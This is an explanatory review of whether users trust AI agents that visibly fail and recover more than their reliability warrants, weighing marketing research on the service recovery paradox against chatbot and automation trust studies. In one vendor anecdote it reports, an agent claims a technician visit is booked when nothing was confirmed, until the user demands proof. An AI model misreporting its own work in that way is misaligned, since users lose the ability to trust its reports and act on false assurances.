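# Whether AI agents that visibly fail and recover are trusted more than their reliability warrants

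## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with limited supervision. Because agents work in steps, users sometimes see an agent make a mistake and then correct it. Some vendors claim that users who see this trust the agent more than if nothing had gone wrong. Marketing researchers have debated the same idea about firms, known as the service recovery paradox, since the early 1990s. A further question for AI agents is whether the trust that follows a recovery is higher than the agent's record justifies.

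*Can AI Assistants Make Mistakes?*, a 2026 article by Pine, a company that sells an AI assistant, describes a typical case. A user asked for car rental quotes at Chicago O'Hare airport, but the agent booked a car. It then acknowledged the mistake, apologised, went back to the rental site to cancel the reservation, started the task over and delivered the quotes. Suppose another user makes the same request to a different agent and gets the quotes without any error. Both users get the same prices, but only the first has seen an agent fail and recover, and they may differ in how readily they let an agent handle their next booking.

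The user at O'Hare saw a visible recovery, in which the user sees the agent make an error and then correct it within the same task. A recovery paradox occurs if people think more highly of an agent after a repaired failure than they would have if nothing had failed. Overtrust occurs if people trust or rely on an agent more than its reliability warrants, and either can happen without the other.

An article from the vendor Pine states the paradox directly, claiming that assistants that err and recover "often earn more trust" than those with no visible errors. It supports this with two customer stories, but no comparison with customers who saw nothing go wrong. *Error Messages for AI Agents*, from another vendor, CallSphere, makes a weaker claim, that whether people trust or abandon an agent depends on how it recovers rather than how often it errs. These articles show that the belief circulates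 among people who sell agents, but they are not evidence that it is true.

### Trust, reliance and their neighbours

Lee and See (2004) describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Later surveys still use this definition, which comes from their review *Trust in automation*. Reliance is the behavior that follows, which with an AI agent means delegating a task, accepting the result, or leaving the result unchecked. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to depend on a system they do not much trust.

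Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they could depend on, rely on and count on a bank's chatbot. Although the question includes the word "rely", the answers still measure an attitude. Other studies use longer standard scales or a single question.

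Measuring reliance requires observing people's behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, saw the advice, and could then revise their decision. The simplest measures count how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Those counts do not distinguish sensible reliance from blind reliance, so 13 of the papers also measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and 8 measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

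This routine is hard to apply to agents, because someone who delegates a booking has usually made no decision of their own to compare with the agent's. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, instead asked 73 experienced users how various failures would affect their willingness to keep delegating. The users' answers are intentions, which Lee and See place between trust and behaviour. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers distinguish well-calibrated trust from appropriate reliance but measure the two in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a user follows the AI's predictions.

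A result about how much people like an agent cannot stand in for a result about how much they trust it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which at one point made a false statement about health. Later either Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot corrected it. The questionnaire measured liking with items such as whether Drew was pleasant to be with, and trustworthiness with separate items. Average liking was nearly the same in all three groups, between 6.07 and 6.25 out of 7, but average trustworthiness was 5.59 where Drew made the correction and about 4.8 in the other two groups.

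Satisfaction, the usual measure in marketing, can't show whether people trust an agent more than its reliability warrants, because it measures how people feel about a particular episode. A person can be very pleased with how a firm handled a problem and still expect the problem to come back. In *Where service recovery meets its paradox*, for example, Edström, Nylander and colleagues (2022) used a scale from −10 to +10 on which zero meant "as satisfied as with error-free service".

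An agent's reliability is how often it delivers a correct result on a specified kind of task. A run counts as a success if the agent makes an error but fixes it before delivering the result. The definition specifies the kind of task because an agent that is right 90% of the time on price quotes may do far worse at disputing a bill.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's reliability. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, criticizes much empirical work for still asking for one overall trust rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability and changes as people gain experience. Testing calibration therefore requires measuring the agent's reliability as well as people's trust.

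### Three comparisons

Suppose people rate their trust in a new agent at 60 out of 100 before using it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The average rating is 85 after a task that goes smoothly, 75 after a task with an error that the agent visibly fixes, and 40 after a task with an error that nobody fixes.

The same data can show a gain or a loss in trust, depending on the comparison. Trust is 35 points higher after recovery than after unrepaired failure, and 15 points higher after the recovery than before it in the same people. But it is 10 points lower in the recovery group than in a group that saw no failure. Either of the first two results could be reported as recovery building trust, even though the data show no recovery paradox.

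Comparing repaired with unrepaired failure shows that fixing an error is better than leaving it, which few would dispute. It doesn't show whether the failure reduced trust overall. Sen and Lee's experiment has a similar design, because every participant saw the chatbot, Drew, get something wrong. It compares a chatbot that corrects itself with one that somebody else corrects. One participant reported that Drew's correction had reinforced their trust, but without a group that never saw the false statement, the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted Drew if it hadn't made the error.

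Comparing trust before a failure with trust after the recovery does not isolate the failure's effect, because trust also changes for other reasons. New users of an agent know little about it, and seeing it finish any task may raise their opinion. In the example above, the group that saw the failure improved by 15 points, but the no-failure group gained 25, so the 15 points are not evidence that the failure helped. Some marketing researchers have nonetheless treated the before-and-after comparison as a test of the paradox. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007), a meta-analysis of this literature, defines the paradox as satisfaction after a recovery that exceeds satisfaction before the failure. It lists six studies that used a no-failure control group and four that measured the same people before and after.

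Only the comparison of recovery with no failure tests the paradox. Measuring both groups before and after is better still, since it shows whether they started at the same level. The two groups also need to end up with the same outcome. Edström and colleagues describe a hotel that has double-booked a room and upgrades the guest to a suite. If that guest leaves happier than one who got the ordinary room, the suite alone may explain the difference. For agents, the equivalent precaution is to give both groups an identical final result and, ideally, to vary the apology separately from the fix. An apology is a form of trust repair, which is anything a system says or does to restore trust after a failure. In Pine's story, the apology came together with the cancelled reservation and the correct quotes.

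Some recent work includes the necessary control. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment with error-present and errorless conditions that measured trust in an adviser on a 100-point scale and willingness to use the adviser again. However, the AI in that experiment corrects a human adviser's mistake, which is related to but different from an agent fixing its own errors.

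### A paradox without overtrust, and the reverse

Comparing people who saw an agent recover from a failure with people who saw no failure cannot establish overtrust, even if the comparison is perfect. Let *r* be the agent's reliability, *R* the average estimate of that reliability among people who saw a recovery, and *N* the average estimate among people who saw no failure. There is a recovery paradox if *R* > *N*, and overtrust after recovery if *R* > *r*. The first condition does not involve *r*, so a paradox of any size could occur without overtrust.

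Take an agent that is right 90% of the time. Four combinations are possible:

| Estimate after recovery | Estimate after a clean run | Recovery paradox | Overtrust after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | no | yes |
| 80% | 70% | yes | no |
| 94% | 88% | yes | yes |
| 85% | 88% | no | no |

If people who saw the agent fail and recover estimate its reliability at 95%, and people who saw no failure estimate it at 98%, both groups overestimate it, but the recovery group is closer to the truth. If the estimates are 80% and 70%, both groups underestimate the agent, and seeing the recovery helps by bringing trust closer to its real reliability. Estimates of 94% and 88% are the worrying case, because the no-failure group is only slightly too cautious and seeing a recovery raises trust above the agent's real reliability.

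*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, expresses calibration as a person's estimated trust minus the system's estimated trustworthiness. Calibration counts as good if the gap, in either direction, is no larger than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, the people who say 95% would count as well calibrated, but those who say 98% would not. *CRiDiT* recommends a lower threshold where the risks are higher.

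A few percentage points of misplaced trust matter if they change what people do. Suppose checking a result takes 4 minutes and always reveals an error, while an uncaught error wastes an hour. If the agent is 90% reliable, skipping the check wastes 6 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. Someone who believes the agent is 88% reliable expects to lose 7.2 minutes by skipping the check, so they correctly check. If seeing a recovery raises that belief to 94%, they expect to lose only 3.6 minutes and wrongly skip it. Someone who believes the agent is 80% or 70% reliable also checks, so their undertrust does no harm in this setting.

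Most studies cannot place their participants in this table because they have no value for the *r* column. A trustworthiness score of 5.59 out of 7 cannot be compared with a percentage such as 90%. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that did try to relate trust to what a system could do. Even in these, the most common method was to check whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This method, which they call a relative measure, can show that people tell good systems from bad ones, but not whether they overrate both. Other studies correlate trust with reliability as the reliability varies, which shows whether trust rises and falls with reliability but not whether it changes too much.

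The method that comes closest to measuring overtrust is to calculate the ideal behaviour and see how far people depart from it. In one experiment described in the survey, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, either by hand or by passing images to an automated aid, and earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could use the aid's reliability to calculate how many images a participant ought to hand over. Delegating 18 might then count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. Only 18 of the 96 papers used a behavioural measure of this kind, and its results can be ambiguous, because someone who hands over too many images may trust the aid too much or may just want less work.

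A study could test both claims by using an agent of known reliability and randomly assigning people to see either a visible recovery or a clean run with the same result. It would ask everyone to estimate the agent's reliability as a percentage, then record how often they check its later work.

### Visible recovery and later success

Studies of chatbots and automation often report that trust "recovers" after a failure even though nobody has repaired anything. For example, in an experiment by Følstad and colleagues, 257 people each did three banking tasks with a chatbot that broke down on the first, the second, the third or none of them. In one of the breakdown tasks, participants asked what to do about an unknown transaction in their account. The chatbot misunderstood the question, asked them to reword it, misunderstood again, and finally said it could not help. The participants then moved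 on to the next task, which went well.

A chatbot that fails to explain an unknown transaction but then helps with car insurance shows later success, meaning good performance on a new task after an earlier failure that was never repaired. Følstad and colleagues found that trust for a specific task returned after the chatbot completed a subsequent one, which they call a bounce-back effect. This may be partly because the questions asked each time about the task just finished. A participant could rate the chatbot highly for help with car insurance and still never ask it about a strange transaction again. Participants rated their overall trust once, at the end, and it was lower the more recent the breakdown.

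The distinction matters because later success shows that the agent can do some other task, while a visible recovery shows that it fixed an error on this one. How much a recovery should reassure anyone depends on how often the agent errs (its error rate) and what share of those errors it notices and fixes (its catch rate).

It also matters who notices the error. In Pine's other story, the agent reported that it had booked a visit from an internet technician, but no appointment had been confirmed. The user found this out and demanded proof, and the agent then called the provider and got a real confirmation number. This is a recovery because the task was eventually completed, but the user had to catch the error. If the user had not checked, it would have been a silent error, one that neither the agent nor the user notices, and the task would have seemed successful until no technician came.

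Outside the laboratory, some agents that seem never to have failed have made errors that nobody noticed, which complicates comparing them with agents that visibly fail and recover. In an experiment, the researcher can make sure that a run without visible failures has no hidden ones either, but an ordinary user knows only that nothing seemed to go wrong. The users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated more severe failures as harder to notice.

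## Do customers think better of a firm after a repaired failure than after none?

In 1990 Christopher Hart, James Heskett and Earl Sasser wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that a good recovery can "create more goodwill than if things had gone smoothly in the first place". Two years later Michael McCollough and Sundar Bharadwaj called this idea the recovery paradox. By 1997 Philip Kotler had written in his marketing textbook that customers whose complaints a firm settles well often become more loyal than customers who never had a complaint.

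Later studies disagreed, and reviewers classified at least one of them differently. In *An Empirical Examination of the Moderators of the Service Recovery Paradox*, Magnini (2004) lists a 2002 study by Maxham and Netemeyer among those that failed to find the paradox, while De Matos and colleagues list it among those that found it. Maxham and Netemeyer followed customers through more than one failure, which may be why reviewers interpreted their results differently.

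### Why a repair might please customers more than good service

Researchers have proposed three explanations, one of which is that a repair can exceed customers' expectations. After a failure, customers form an idea of how the firm will put things right and compare the actual repair with that. A hotel guest who expects an argument at the desk but gets a better room within five minutes is pleasantly surprised, while a guest whose stay goes to plan has no such surprise. This only works while customers expect little. Sousa and Voss, in *The effects of service failures and recovery on customer loyalty in e-services*, point out that customers get used to rising standards of repair, which leaves firms less room to delight them.

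Another explanation is that a failure makes customers pay attention. They know the usual order of events in a hotel or restaurant, which psychologists call a script, and they hardly notice a service that follows it. A failure breaks the script and makes them watch closely, so what the staff do about the problem counts for more in their final judgement than the room or the food. By the same logic, a bad repair would count for more too.

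The remaining explanation is that a failure makes customers unsure of the firm, and fair redress then shows them that the firm is able and willing to correct a problem. This is the closest of the three explanations to what vendors say about AI agents, and the only one that directly predicts higher trust, not just higher satisfaction.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

De Matos and colleagues searched ten databases and found 319 articles from 1987 to 2006, to which they added 14 dissertations. Of these 333 works, 42 were theoretical and 291 reported data on service failure or recovery, but only 21 tested the paradox. Those 21 works contained 24 independent samples and 45 separate results.

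For each result, de Matos and colleagues took the average rating from customers who had a failure and a strong recovery, subtracted the average from customers who had no failure, and divided the difference by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings vary). A positive number indicates a paradox. They converted each number into a correlation, *r*, gave larger samples more weight in the averages, and corrected for the questionnaires' unreliability. The comparison included only strong recoveries, so these weighted averages do not describe an ordinary repair. They also combine studies that had a no-failure group with before-and-after studies.

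| Outcome | Samples | People | Average *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | .125 | .032 to .217 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −.072 | −.143 to −.002 |
| Word of mouth | 6 | 672 | −.080 | −.227 to .066 |
| Corporate image | 2 | 762 | −.084 | −.282 to .113 |

Customers were more satisfied after a failure with a strong recovery than after no failure. The effect was *r* = .125, which for groups of equal size is a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.25). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random customer from the recovery group would be more satisfied than a random customer from the no-failure group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. De Matos and colleagues call this a medium effect, but it is closer to small by the usual benchmarks for standardised differences (0.2 is small, 0.5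 is medium).

None of the other outcomes improved. The paper's figures for buying again are slightly inconsistent. The interval in the table excludes zero, which should mean a p-value below .05, but the paper reports p = .068 and treats the result as non-significant. Elsewhere it gives the interval's upper end as +.002. The average is negative in every case, so the only doubt is whether a repaired failure makes customers slightly less willing to return or makes no difference.

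To explain why customers would be more pleased with a firm but no more willing to go back, De Matos and colleagues suggest that people judge their satisfaction by the repair, including any free service or refund, but remember the original failure when they think about buying again. An earlier meta-analysis found that satisfaction explains less than a quarter of the variation in intentions to buy again. In a study of why customers stay with a firm when they could leave, the most important of 28 reasons was that nothing bad had happened.

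Of these outcomes, buying again is the most similar to delegating another task to an agent. If the pattern held for agents, users could rate a recovery highly and still delegate no more work than before.

### How solid is the satisfaction result?

The positive average depends on leaving out one study, Oh (2003), which compared 30,905 people in a recovery group with 17,278 in a no-failure group and found the opposite of a paradox (*r* = −.149). De Matos and colleagues excluded it as an outlier because of its size, and they report in a note that including it would have changed the average for satisfaction from .125 to −.135. Excluding it is defensible, since it would have carried more than nine-tenths of the total weight, but a large sample is normally a reason to trust a study. A random-effects analysis would have been a compromise, because it keeps one huge sample from dominating the average.

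De Matos and colleagues calculated a fail-safe number of 27 to see whether unpublished studies could overturn the result, and thought it unlikely that so many null studies had gone unpublished. The number is less reassuring than it looks, because it is how many studies with no effect would lower the average *r* to .05 (18 × (.125 − .05)/.05 = 27). That is a tiny effect, and the calculation does not test whether it would still be statistically significant.

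The result also comes almost entirely from hotels, without which the overall average would be close to zero. The average was .495 in the four hotel samples, .044 in the five restaurant samples and −.057 in the nine samples from other services. De Matos and colleagues suggest that hotel guests cannot easily leave mid-trip, so they ask for redress and are more likely to get it.

Studies with weaker methods tended to find a larger paradox. The average effect was .192 in studies that measured people more than once and .042 in studies that measured them once. Many of the studies with repeated measurements were before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker tests of the paradox. The average was .184 for students and .060 for other participants. Neither difference quite reached significance at the 5% level. The paradox also tended to be smaller in samples where the satisfaction questionnaire was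 more reliable (a correlation of −.62).

Small samples may, however, have hidden a real effect in some of the satisfaction studies. Their recovery groups averaged only 57 people, while reliably detecting an effect of this size takes about 251 in each group. When de Matos and colleagues kept only the four samples with at least a moderate chance of detecting it, the average effect rose to .334. But they had already removed Oh's sample, which had by far the best chance of detecting a paradox.

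Only one of the 24 samples includes trust, the outcome that matters most here. Kau and Loh (2006) found that customers who were satisfied from the start trusted the firm more than customers who had complained and were satisfied with the response. This counts against the idea that fair redress lifts trust above its original level. But it is only one survey, and it does not show whether either group trusted the firm more than its record deserved.

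### When is a paradox more likely?

Mixed results could mean that the paradox occurs only under certain conditions. Researchers have proposed four: the failure is mild, it is the customer's first with the firm, its cause is temporary, and the firm had little control over it. De Matos and colleagues could not test any of these conditions because too few studies had varied them. Only four samples compared mild with severe failures.

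Most of the direct evidence comes from one researcher. Magnini wrote 15 versions of a story about a hotel stay, varying the failure and its background, and asked students how satisfied they would be. Four conditions affected their answers in the expected direction. After a severe failure, even an excellent repair was unlikely to restore satisfaction to its earlier level. Students who read about an earlier failure at the same hotel were harder to satisfy. They were more forgiving when the hotel could not have foreseen the problem and when it seemed unlikely to happen again. Magnini also found them more forgiving of failures in how the service was delivered than of failures in its outcome. Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007) conclude in *The service recovery paradox* that a repaired failure can raise satisfaction above its earlier level under the right conditions, but acknowledge that they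 used business students and a single type of service.

Other studies fit parts of this account. Smith and Bolton (1998) found that when a restaurant had run out of a dish, customers who thought this happened regularly were less satisfied and less likely to return. Several studies have also found that severe failures are harder to repair. A hotel can easily make up for a queue at the desk with an apology or a discount, but this is harder if the queue makes a guest miss a flight.

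These conditions are reasonable, but they make the claim harder to refute, because almost any failed test can be explained by saying the service failure was too severe or too predictable. Field data provide a partial check on this.

### What happened among real customers

Sousa and Voss surveyed 5,942 customers of a Portuguese online bank. They measured loyalty from 1 to 5 by averaging customers' intentions to keep using the site and to recommend it. The 5,030 customers who had had no problem in the past six months averaged 4.16. Another 695 had had a problem, and the bank had solved it for 389 of them. Those 389 averaged 4.01, so they were slightly less loyal on average than those who had no problem.

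Within that group, however, 29 people gave the repair the highest rating, and their loyalty averaged 4.48. The 116 who gave it the next highest rating averaged 4.14, about the same as customers with no problem. Sousa and Voss conclude that the paradox is real but limited to delighted customers, who made up about 4% of those with a problem. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because they sorted customers by how they rated the repair, not by what the bank had done. People who tend to give top marks would give them to both the repair and the loyalty questions, which could create the same pattern without any paradox.

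Michel and Meuter (2008), in *The service recovery paradox*, reached a similar conclusion about traditional banking. Sousa and Voss report that only 5.4% of customers in that study were delighted with the recovery. The paradox amounted to 0.16 points in satisfaction and 0.18 in willingness to recommend, on five-point scales. Michel and Meuter consider the paradox too rare to justify providing poor service and then an outstanding repair.

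These surveys still rely on what customers say. *O tratamento das reclamações e a recuperação de clientes* (Rosário, 2009) studied what customers did, using records of 48,006 contacts with the call centre of Banco Comercial Português in early 2008. Of the 39,473 contacts with complete data, 5,567 were complaints. Rosário checked whether each customer held more of the bank's products, such as accounts or cards, a year later. The number had grown for 26.2% of complaints and 27.5% of other contacts, so there was no sign of a paradox. There was still none when the comparison was restricted to mild problems or to people who called only once, although both restrictions should have made a paradox more likely to appear.

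Rosário reported a paradox for complaints that the bank closed on the same day, but the difference (28.1% against 27.7%) is far too small to distinguish from chance with 1,597 such complaints. It also disappears among customers who called more than once. Speed does not explain the pattern, because the advantage is larger for complaints that took five days (28.4% against 24.4%), while those that took four days show a large disadvantage.

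The results were slightly different for the bank's profit on each customer. After six months, profits had risen more often for complainants than for other callers, at least among repeat callers. After 18 months, this was true only of a few groups, such as repeat callers aged 36 to 55. If the gain fades within 18 months, that is a reason to distrust any study that measures opinions right after the repair, as most laboratory experiments do.

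The comparison has two serious flaws, though. Only calls that the bank had recorded as expressing displeasure counted as complaints, so the "other" callers included some who had called to get an error corrected. The records also show when the bank closed a complaint, but not whether the customer was happy with the answer. The study is good evidence that complaining customers as a whole do not become better customers, but weaker evidence about those who received an excellent repair.

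Later research has not overturned the 2007 findings, largely because researchers moved on to other questions. Gelbrich and Roschk's *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (2011) examined how compensation, staff behaviour and procedures affect customers' sense of fairness, and through it their satisfaction and loyalty. It shows which repairs work better but does not compare any of them with having no failure, and it leaves out trust because only a few studies had measured it. *Boundary-breaking opportunities in service failure and recovery* (2025), by Mirza, Grégoire and colleagues, examined 19 reviews published since 2016. By its account, these reviews mostly map themes and propose new research, and none recalculates the size of the paradox.

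Gelbrich and Roschk help explain why satisfaction and loyalty diverge. They separate satisfaction with how a firm handled one complaint from satisfaction with the firm overall, and find that loyalty depends mainly on the latter. A customer can be delighted with the handling and think no better of the firm. In two experiments reported in *The impact of the recovery paradox on retailer‐customer relationships* (2009), the result depended on what students were asked. The students imagined that a video store had supplied a faulty product and then made up for it. Their satisfaction with the relationship rose above the no-failure level, but their satisfaction with the store only returned to it.

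### Failed repairs and second failures

A firm that tries to repair a failure also risks disappointing the customer a second time. Marketing researchers call a failure followed by a poor recovery a double deviation. In the survey by Sousa and Voss, loyalty averaged 3.82 among customers whose problem remained unsolved, but 3.29 among those whose problem the bank solved in a way that left them very dissatisfied. The second group had just 14 people, but the result suggests that customers can mind the handling of a problem more than the problem itself. The expectation and attention explanations both predict this.

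Maxham and Netemeyer argued that a good recovery brings paradoxical gains only in the short run, because after several failures customers conclude that something is wrong with the firm itself. A second failure is harder to blame on bad luck than the first. This matters for any service that people use often, and for AI agents in particular.

### Do the findings carry over to AI agents?

Some features of agents make a paradox more likely. When an agent corrects itself before it delivers a result, the failure is usually mild and affects the process, not the outcome. Magnini found people more forgiving of both kinds of failure. An agent that notices its own mistake may also spare the user from having to complain. Firms often learn of a problem only when a customer reports it, and on average only about 11% of customers complain, according to the American Marketing Association's *Learning to love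 your complaining customers* (2020).

But agents usually have less to offer than a hotel, which can upgrade the room or waive the bill. In Pine's car rental story, the user got an apology and the same quotes an error-free run would have produced, only later. If the paradox in hotels comes from generous compensation, most agents have no equivalent to offer. Users can also leave more easily than hotel guests, by switching to another agent or doing the task themselves. In both respects, agents resemble services outside hotels and restaurants, where the average effect was −.057.

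Sousa and Voss found their delighted customers in an online service with little human contact, so a paradox may not require a sympathetic employee. They also suggest that people who think they caused a failure may expect less from the repair and so be easier to please. Someone who gave an agent a vague instruction might react this way. The user at O'Hare had no reason to take the blame, and that case also doesn't meet the condition that the firm had little control over the failure.

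Frequent use creates a further problem because users soon see more than one failure. Suppose an agent makes a visible error in one task out of ten, and errors occur independently. After seven tasks, more than half of its users will have seen at least one error, and after twenty, about 61% will have seen two or more. A hotel guest might go years between failures, but someone who delegates work every day could see a second one within a week or two. If the paradox occurs only when there has been no earlier failure, most of the recoveries that regular users see will come too late to produce it.

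The hardest condition for an agent to meet is that the cause of the failure must be temporary. A hotel clerk who loses a reservation may be tired or new, and the guest will probably deal with someone else next time. An agent usually does its next task with the same model and instructions, and cancelling a mistaken booking doesn't change whatever led the agent to make it.

Sometimes the cause of an agent's failure does go away. A website may have been down, or the vendor may replace the model and remove the fault for every user at once. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so a request that failed may well succeed on the second attempt even though the cause remains. An agent that misreads a certain kind of request one time in ten will go on misreading it at about that rate.

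The paradox depends on whether people believe the cause of the failure was temporary, and users of an agent have little evidence to judge this by. Those who mistake a lasting weakness for a one-off slip are the most likely to be impressed by the repair, and they would also expect fewer errors than the agent will make.

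## Do people trust a machine that fails and recovers more than one that never fails?

Marketing researchers seldom measure trust, but researchers who study robots, chatbots and automated aids routinely do. In their experiments with a no-failure group, people generally trust a machine less if they have seen it fail, even when it works well afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from machines that worked well after a failure, not machines that corrected it, so it only indirectly shows how people react when an agent corrects its own mistake.

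### A chatbot that breaks down

The banking chatbot experiment by Følstad and colleagues has a proper no-failure group. They randomly assigned 257 participants in the UK to eight groups of 30 to 36. About half did three tasks that people consider risky or complex: reporting a card that a cash machine had kept, asking about an unknown transaction, and asking about car insurance abroad. The other half did more routine tasks, such as asking about loan rates. The table shows average overall trust at the end, out of 7, grouped by when the chatbot broke down.

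| Breakdown | Riskier tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A breakdown on the first task lowered overall trust by 0.8 or 0.9 points (about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations), even though the chatbot then completed two tasks without trouble. A breakdown on the last task lowered it by 1.6 to 1.8 points (about 1.3 standard deviations). Both effects are much larger than the paradox that de Matos and colleagues found for customer satisfaction, which was an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the tasks were risky or routine made no significant difference.

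The timing of the breakdown affected trust even though all three breakdown groups saw the same record of two successes and one failure. Følstad and colleagues suggest that people may remember a recent breakdown better, or that the successes after an early breakdown may rebuild trust. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because an earlier breakdown was always followed by both more time and more successes.

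A single trust rating at the end may also hide part of the effect of an early failure. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) had people report changes in their trust while working with a robot. Ratings taken only after a run concealed the trust people had lost when the robot became unreliable early on. Someone who ends up fairly satisfied with an agent may have doubted it for much of the task.

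After the chatbot experiment, participants also rated how much they had previously used customer service chatbots. The groups ranked in the same order on this rating as on trust, from 4.7 in the two groups with no breakdown to 3.7 and 4.0 in the groups with a late one. The breakdowns may have affected how participants remembered their past use. Alternatively, people with less chatbot experience may have been assigned to the late-breakdown groups by chance. If so, part of the difference in trust existed before the experiment, though probably not all of it.

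### Does the bounce-back exceed the no-failure level?

The bounce-back effect appears in the separate trust ratings that participants gave after each task. The averages for the riskier tasks were:

| Breakdown | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Card: 5.90 | Transaction: 4.46 | Insurance: 5.58 |
| First task | Transaction: 1.10 | Card: 6.14 | Insurance: 5.53 |
| Second task | Card: 5.83 | Transaction: 1.03 | Insurance: 5.02 |
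| Third task | Card: 5.84 | Insurance: 5.27 | Transaction: 1.18 |

The gap in the second column looks like a recovery paradox but may reflect a difference in tasks. People who had just seen a breakdown rated the chatbot 6.14 on their second task, which was about a lost card, while people who had seen none rated it 4.46 on theirs, which was about an unknown transaction. The breakdown always happened on the transaction task, so moving the breakdown meant changing the order of the tasks. Even when the chatbot handled the transaction question properly, people trusted its answer less than its answers to the other questions. In that version it took down some details and told customers that a member of staff would be in touch, which may not have reassured them much.

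The third task allows a fairer comparison, because the group with no failure and the groups whose breakdown came in the first or second task all did the same task last. With the riskier tasks, trust was slightly lower after an earlier breakdown (5.53 and 5.02) than after none (5.58). With the routine tasks, it was slightly higher (6.13 and 5.85, compared with 5.61). With about 31 people per group, chance could easily produce differences of a third of a point, so the results show little sign of a paradox or of lasting damage to trust in an unrelated task.

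Følstad and colleagues also suggest that people may rate a task less harshly when the breakdown comes later, but this appears to rest on a mistake. For a breakdown on the third task, the table they cite gives 3.3 and 3.7, which are the overall trust scores. Their detailed analysis gives task ratings of 1.18 and 1.19, about as low as for earlier breakdowns.

The chatbot recovered only by succeeding at later tasks, since it never went back to the question it had failed on. Følstad and colleagues leave open whether a repair message could restore overall trust as a later successful task might.

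After the chatbot failed on the first of the riskier tasks and succeeded on the second, a few participants described their mood as "relieved" or "reassured". Each word appeared three times in a group of 33. This feeling could help make people trust a chatbot that recovers more than one that never fails. Relief requires an earlier worry, so people who had seen no breakdown had less reason to feel it. But the group that saw the failure still ended the experiment with less overall trust than the no-failure group.

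### Small drops in reliability

Følstad and colleagues, citing Lu and Sarter's *Feedback on system or operator performance* (2019), mention that people trust automated agents more after recovery from minor drops in reliability, but not after larger ones. On a quick reading, this means that a small failure followed by recovery leaves trust higher than it would otherwise have been, which sounds close to a paradox.

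The experiment actually compared two kinds of failure. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, whose survey also covers it, participants trusted the system more after a small, short drop in reliability than after a large, short one. This shows that small failures damage trust less than large ones, which is not a paradox. The result would hold, for example, if trust started at 70 and fell to 68 after a small drop and to 55 after a large one (invented numbers).

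Lu and Sarter designed the experiment to find out what kind of feedback helps people notice when an automated aid becomes more or less reliable, not to test the paradox. Two groups of ten people identified targets with the help of an aid. One group received feedback on the aid's performance and the other on their own. Each of four scenarios changed the aid's reliability by a different amount or for a different length of time. Feedback on the aid helped people adjust their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the changes were large and long, but did not affect their trust ratings. With ten people in each group, a comparison between the groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations.

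Trust might also stay high after a small drop in accuracy because people hardly notice it. An aid that is wrong slightly more often for a short time looks much like one having an ordinary run of bad luck. By contrast, a user who watches an AI agent book the wrong car and then cancel the booking knows that something went wrong. "Recovery" in this experiment also means that the aid became more accurate again on new targets. It did not correct its earlier mistakes, so this too is later success.

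### Trust falls faster than it rises

A general pattern in research on automation makes it less likely that people trust a machine that fails and recovers more than one that never fails. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude from their survey that trust falls steeply when a system becomes less reliable but does not rise as much when it becomes more reliable.

In a study by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001), which the survey describes, people estimated how reliable an aid was. When an aid that had been perfect became 80% reliable, people thought it less reliable than an aid that had been at 80% all along. When an aid improved, their estimates lagged behind the improvement, so its earlier failures did not lead people to overestimate its reliability.

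The second finding also matters for the no-failure group. Users who have only seen an agent succeed may be more disappointed by its first error than users who have already seen it make a few. A study that stops after one task would miss this. Visible recoveries could in principle make trust less fragile without raising it, but none of the experiments described here tests that with an agent that repairs its own errors.

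How far trust falls after a failure also depends on the outcome of the task. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people do 40 rounds of a memory task. In each round, participants picked out an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer, and then rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the final answer was also wrong. It also fell slightly further if the participant had picked the right image before seeing the recommendation, though this difference was only marginally significant.

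This suggests that a visible recovery should reduce trust less than an unrepaired failure does, because the final result is good. But in the memory task, the aid never corrected its wrong recommendations, so any good result after one came from the participant. An agent that recovers from its own error might get more credit. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that a good outcome made the loss of trust smaller, whereas a recovery paradox would require trust to rise more than it does after a run without errors.

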